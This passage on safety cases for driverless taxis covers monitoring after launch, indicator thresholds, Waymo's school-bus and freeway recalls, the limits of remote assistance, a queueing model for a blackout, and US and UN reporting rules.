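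Some safety cases go out of date. Their evidence may describe an earlier version of the software, a different sensor, or a city without trams when the vehicle now operates in one that has them. Precise numbers can also hide weak evidence, because a final figure of 10^-8 per hour looks the same whether its factors were measured or guessed by an engineer.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend having people argue against the case and try to find a fact that would overturn it. For the pedestrian claim, an assessor could ask for the results of every test run, including the failed ones, and then choose scenes the developer has never seen, especially ones likely to make both the cameras and the checker fail.

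## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing systems in service

A safety case starts to go out of date once the taxis carry passengers, because the streets and the software change. The fleet also meets situations that were too rare to appear in testing. If a dangerous situation arises about once per million hours of driving, test cars that drive 300,000 hours have a 74% chance of never meeting it. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would meet it about once every 100 days.

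US regulators reasoned similarly when they investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because the cars were covering 2 million miles a week.

### From an indicator to a decision

After launch, the operator's staff collect indicators and check each one against the safety-case assumption it tests. If an indicator crosses its threshold, they must first restrict the taxis' operation enough to remove the danger, because finding the cause can take weeks. Once they have found and fixed the cause, they repeat the tests and lift the restriction.

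Some indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries, while others count warning signs, such as near misses, which are more common and so reveal a problem sooner. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested two warning signs, following distance and time to collision, on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 out of 1 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that following distance looks more dangerous in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Even a good indicator can produce many false alarms, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.

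The illustrative taxi fleet might use the following indicators.

| Property | Indicator | Assumption in the safety case | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failed steering channels | At most 6 in 30 days | 13 in 30 days, or one taxi that loses both channels | Keep the taxis off the motorway and inspect the steering |
| Safety | People the detector missed and the separate checker caught | At most 3 in 30 days | 8 in 30 days, or one person missed by both | Lower the speed limit where many people walk |
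| Security | Correctly signed commands that match no order in the staff log | None | 1 | Block remote commands until staff find the source |

The first two assumptions follow from earlier figures. With two steering channels that each fail at 10^-5 per hour, 1,000 taxis have about six failures in 300,000 hours. In the same time, about 3,000 people step into their lanes, and the detector may miss one in 1,000. If the true rates equal the assumed rates, each monthly count reaches its threshold by chance about once in 100 months. Thresholds high enough to keep false alarms this rare also delay detection of a real change. If steering channels began to fail twice as often, the monthly count would reach its threshold of 13 in only about four months out of ten.

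The security threshold has to be one unexplained command, because even one may mean that an intruder has a staff login. Rejected forged commands would be a poor indicator, since outsiders can send any number of them without getting in.

Service also provides some evidence about the checker, whose claimed miss rate of one in 1,000 was too expensive to test before launch. In a year, the detector should miss about 36 people. If the claim is true, the chance that the checker also misses at least one of them is under 4%. If the checker misses one in 20, it should miss about two of the 36. A single person missed by both systems is therefore strong evidence against the claim, but confirming it would take many years without such a case.

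### School buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars did so until a software update on 20 August 2025, after which they sometimes stopped but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a change in how the software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses, and after the update the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so the car moved off.

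Waymo's monitoring found the first known case involving a school bus on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a committee approved a correction on 30 October. All 3,067 cars had it by 17 November, 18 days after the approval and eight weeks after the first case. Waymo counted 12 related police citations and no collisions. Its chronology lists no restriction on driving near school buses during those eight weeks.

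Austin's school district asked Waymo on 20 November to stop operating while children were getting on and off school buses. The company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 1 December, another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus while children were boarding. The district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo* (2025)).

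On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works, on Waymo vehicles that passed school buses. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the remedy was complete. The cars therefore went on passing buses after the update, but the update may still have made this less frequent. The defect had existed for only about two months before the remedy, while the later incidents could accumulate over a much longer period. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

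### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo responded faster to its first freeway problem. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on 8 June to issue a recall and began installing new software on 16 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

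The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also expanded what remote assistants could do for a car that had entered one.

The problem returned in autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

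California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in other states. In May the company had acted within a day of seven incidents, but this time its cars were still entering closed lanes after eight incidents in five weeks.

Rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operation, so it could leave the taxis running on ordinary streets, as Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) explains. A partial ban also makes it easier for a regulator to act early, because it no longer has to choose between doing nothing and halting the whole service.

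Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 and says each recall seems to cover the whole driverless fleet. The second recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car had stopped for a police officer's signal, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer and it drove into the junction, where it collided with another vehicle. The car had lost information that it needed a moment later, as Uber's test car did in 2018.

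| Recall | Vehicles | First known event | Repair complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | Still in development in late November |
| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 |

### Fast repair or weak testing?

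Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). This view has some merit, because an operator can correct every car within weeks, which is impossible with human drivers who pass school buses. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of danger. A company that looks hard for defects will file more recall notices, and US law requires a notice for a safety defect even if the company has already repaired every car. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that in 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles months after fixing the software that had let them hit chains and gates.

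Waymo's crash record also supports the favourable view. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

The school-bus defect came from an update. A stopped school bus is easy to stage on a test track, so developers should repeat that test after every change. The tests may have missed the defect because they ended once the car had stopped, before it drove on. The freeway case is harder to excuse. By July, Waymo knew about 13 incidents and had written software to prevent more, yet cars entered closed lanes again within months. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the DMV found earlier corrective measures had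 not fixed the problem.

A car that speeds through a construction zone without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, so a falling crash rate does not refute this criticism. The crash record suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, but the recalls suggest that Waymo did not test well enough for some known hazards before release, and especially after repairs. Repairing a defect quickly limits the damage only if the repair works and the operator restricts the cars until it is made.

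The speed also comes partly from Waymo's ownership of every affected car, rather than from automation, because Waymo can update the cars without asking anyone. The maker of the factory robot may have to persuade hundreds of site owners to install an update, and may never see their records of needless stops or near misses.

Proving that a repair works takes time. Eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November are about 1.5 a week. If incidents were independent, the whole fleet would need two weeks on the freeway without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. A tenth of the fleet would need 20 weeks. The real wait would be longer because several cars often enter the same closure. Returning only a few cars is safer for construction workers but provides evidence slowly. Staged closures and trips with a trained driver aboard can supply much of the evidence beforehand.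 Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter.

### What remote assistants can do

According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a British paper for the UN's October meeting lists four kinds of remote support: remote assistance, remote driving, remote termination and remote fleet management. Remote termination disables automated driving until somebody lifts the order, and remote fleet management means monitoring the vehicles without driving them. The example taxi allows remote assistance but not remote driving, so staff can advise it or ask it to pull over but cannot steer it.

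Delay is one reason for these limits. If a reply takes ten seconds, a taxi at 50 km/h travels 139 metres before receiving it. At that speed, the taxi would reach a person who steps out 30 metres ahead in about two seconds. An assistant can therefore help a taxi that is stopped or has time to wait, but cannot prevent an imminent collision. After the Cruise crash in 2023, staff connected within five seconds but were still too late.

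Remote assistants also share their attention among many vehicles. If 20 people serve 1,000 taxis, each is responsible for 50. If each taxi sends one request per half-hour of driving and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, an assistant looks at each taxi less than 2% of the time, and only after it sends a request. A safety driver can catch an error that the system has not recognised, but an assistant almost never can, because a taxi that misreads a situation with high confidence does not send a request. Remote assistance therefore barely changes the share of unrecognised errors that a person catches, and the driving system still has to meet nearly the full requirement.

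Remote assistants also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked an assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, has not yet determined the probable cause. The December recall dealt with the software's own decisions to drive on, so it would not have prevented an assistant's wrong answer.

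A developer could add a safeguard for "no" answers only, since a wrong "yes" just keeps the car waiting, which is harmless. After a "no", the car could wait for a second assistant to agree, or stay put for as long as its own cameras detect flashing red lights.

### When 400 taxis ask at once

The San Francisco blackout showed how quickly requests for help can exceed what staff can handle. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights in a district where 400 of the 1,000 taxis are driving. Those 400 each ask for help every 5 minutes of driving, while the other 600 still ask every 30. As in the earlier example, 20 assistants spend 30 seconds on each request, so they can handle 40 requests a minute.

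If requests had to wait no longer than those 30 seconds, about 92 would arrive every minute. The queue therefore grows until the taxis spend so much time standing that they send only 40. If W is the time from request to answer in minutes, this happens when

400/(5 + W) + 600/(30 + W) = 40, so W ≈ 11.

With 40 requests a minute, each taking 11 minutes, about 430 taxis are standing in the street at once. Some are far from the power cut because all the taxis share one queue.

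| Assistants | How often the 400 taxis ask | Average time to an answer | Taxis standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Every 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 430 |
| 40 | Every 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 125 |
| 60 | Every 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 46 |
| 20 | Every 20 minutes | 30 seconds or slightly more | At least 20 |

The operator could triple the staff, but the extra 40 people would have little to do on most days and would have to be available within minutes. If the taxis could cross most dark junctions by themselves, the usual 20 assistants would be enough, as the last row shows. That team would be working at 98% of capacity, so a small surge would start a queue again. The operator should also stop accepting trips in the affected district and send waiting taxis to the kerb, where they won't block traffic if an assistant is slow to answer.

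The British paper suggests possible new UN requirements for how a vehicle behaves when expected remote support does not arrive. A reasonable rule for the taxi would be to leave the traffic lane if nobody answers within a minute.

### What operators must report and record

The UN instruments adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor vehicles continuously after launch and report on how they perform. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, according to UN News. These duties do not yet bind anyone directly, because R185 is not in force and GTR 26 takes effect only through national law.

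Governments are still settling the details. The British paper on mitigated risk conditions also includes a question about what a manufacturer must report and record after such a stop. If each stop counted as a successful fallback and nobody had to report it, regulators could miss a failure that stopped many vehicles and blocked a whole district.

In the United States, a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners. Separately, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In August 2025, the agency opened an audit of compliance with the order (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). NHTSA's planned voluntary guidance may also cover remote assistance, work zones, and data recording and reporting.

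US rules on data recording also focus on crashes. Federal rules specify what an event data recorder must store if a car has one, but do not require cars to have one. California law requires automated vehicles to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may trigger neither a crash report nor a compulsory recording. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a media report, and much of the later evidence came from cameras on Austin's buses. Construction crews seldom have such cameras, so the taxi's operator should save sensor data whenever the run-time monitor intervenes, a remote assistant overrules the taxi's perception, or the taxi enters a closed lane, even if there is no collision.
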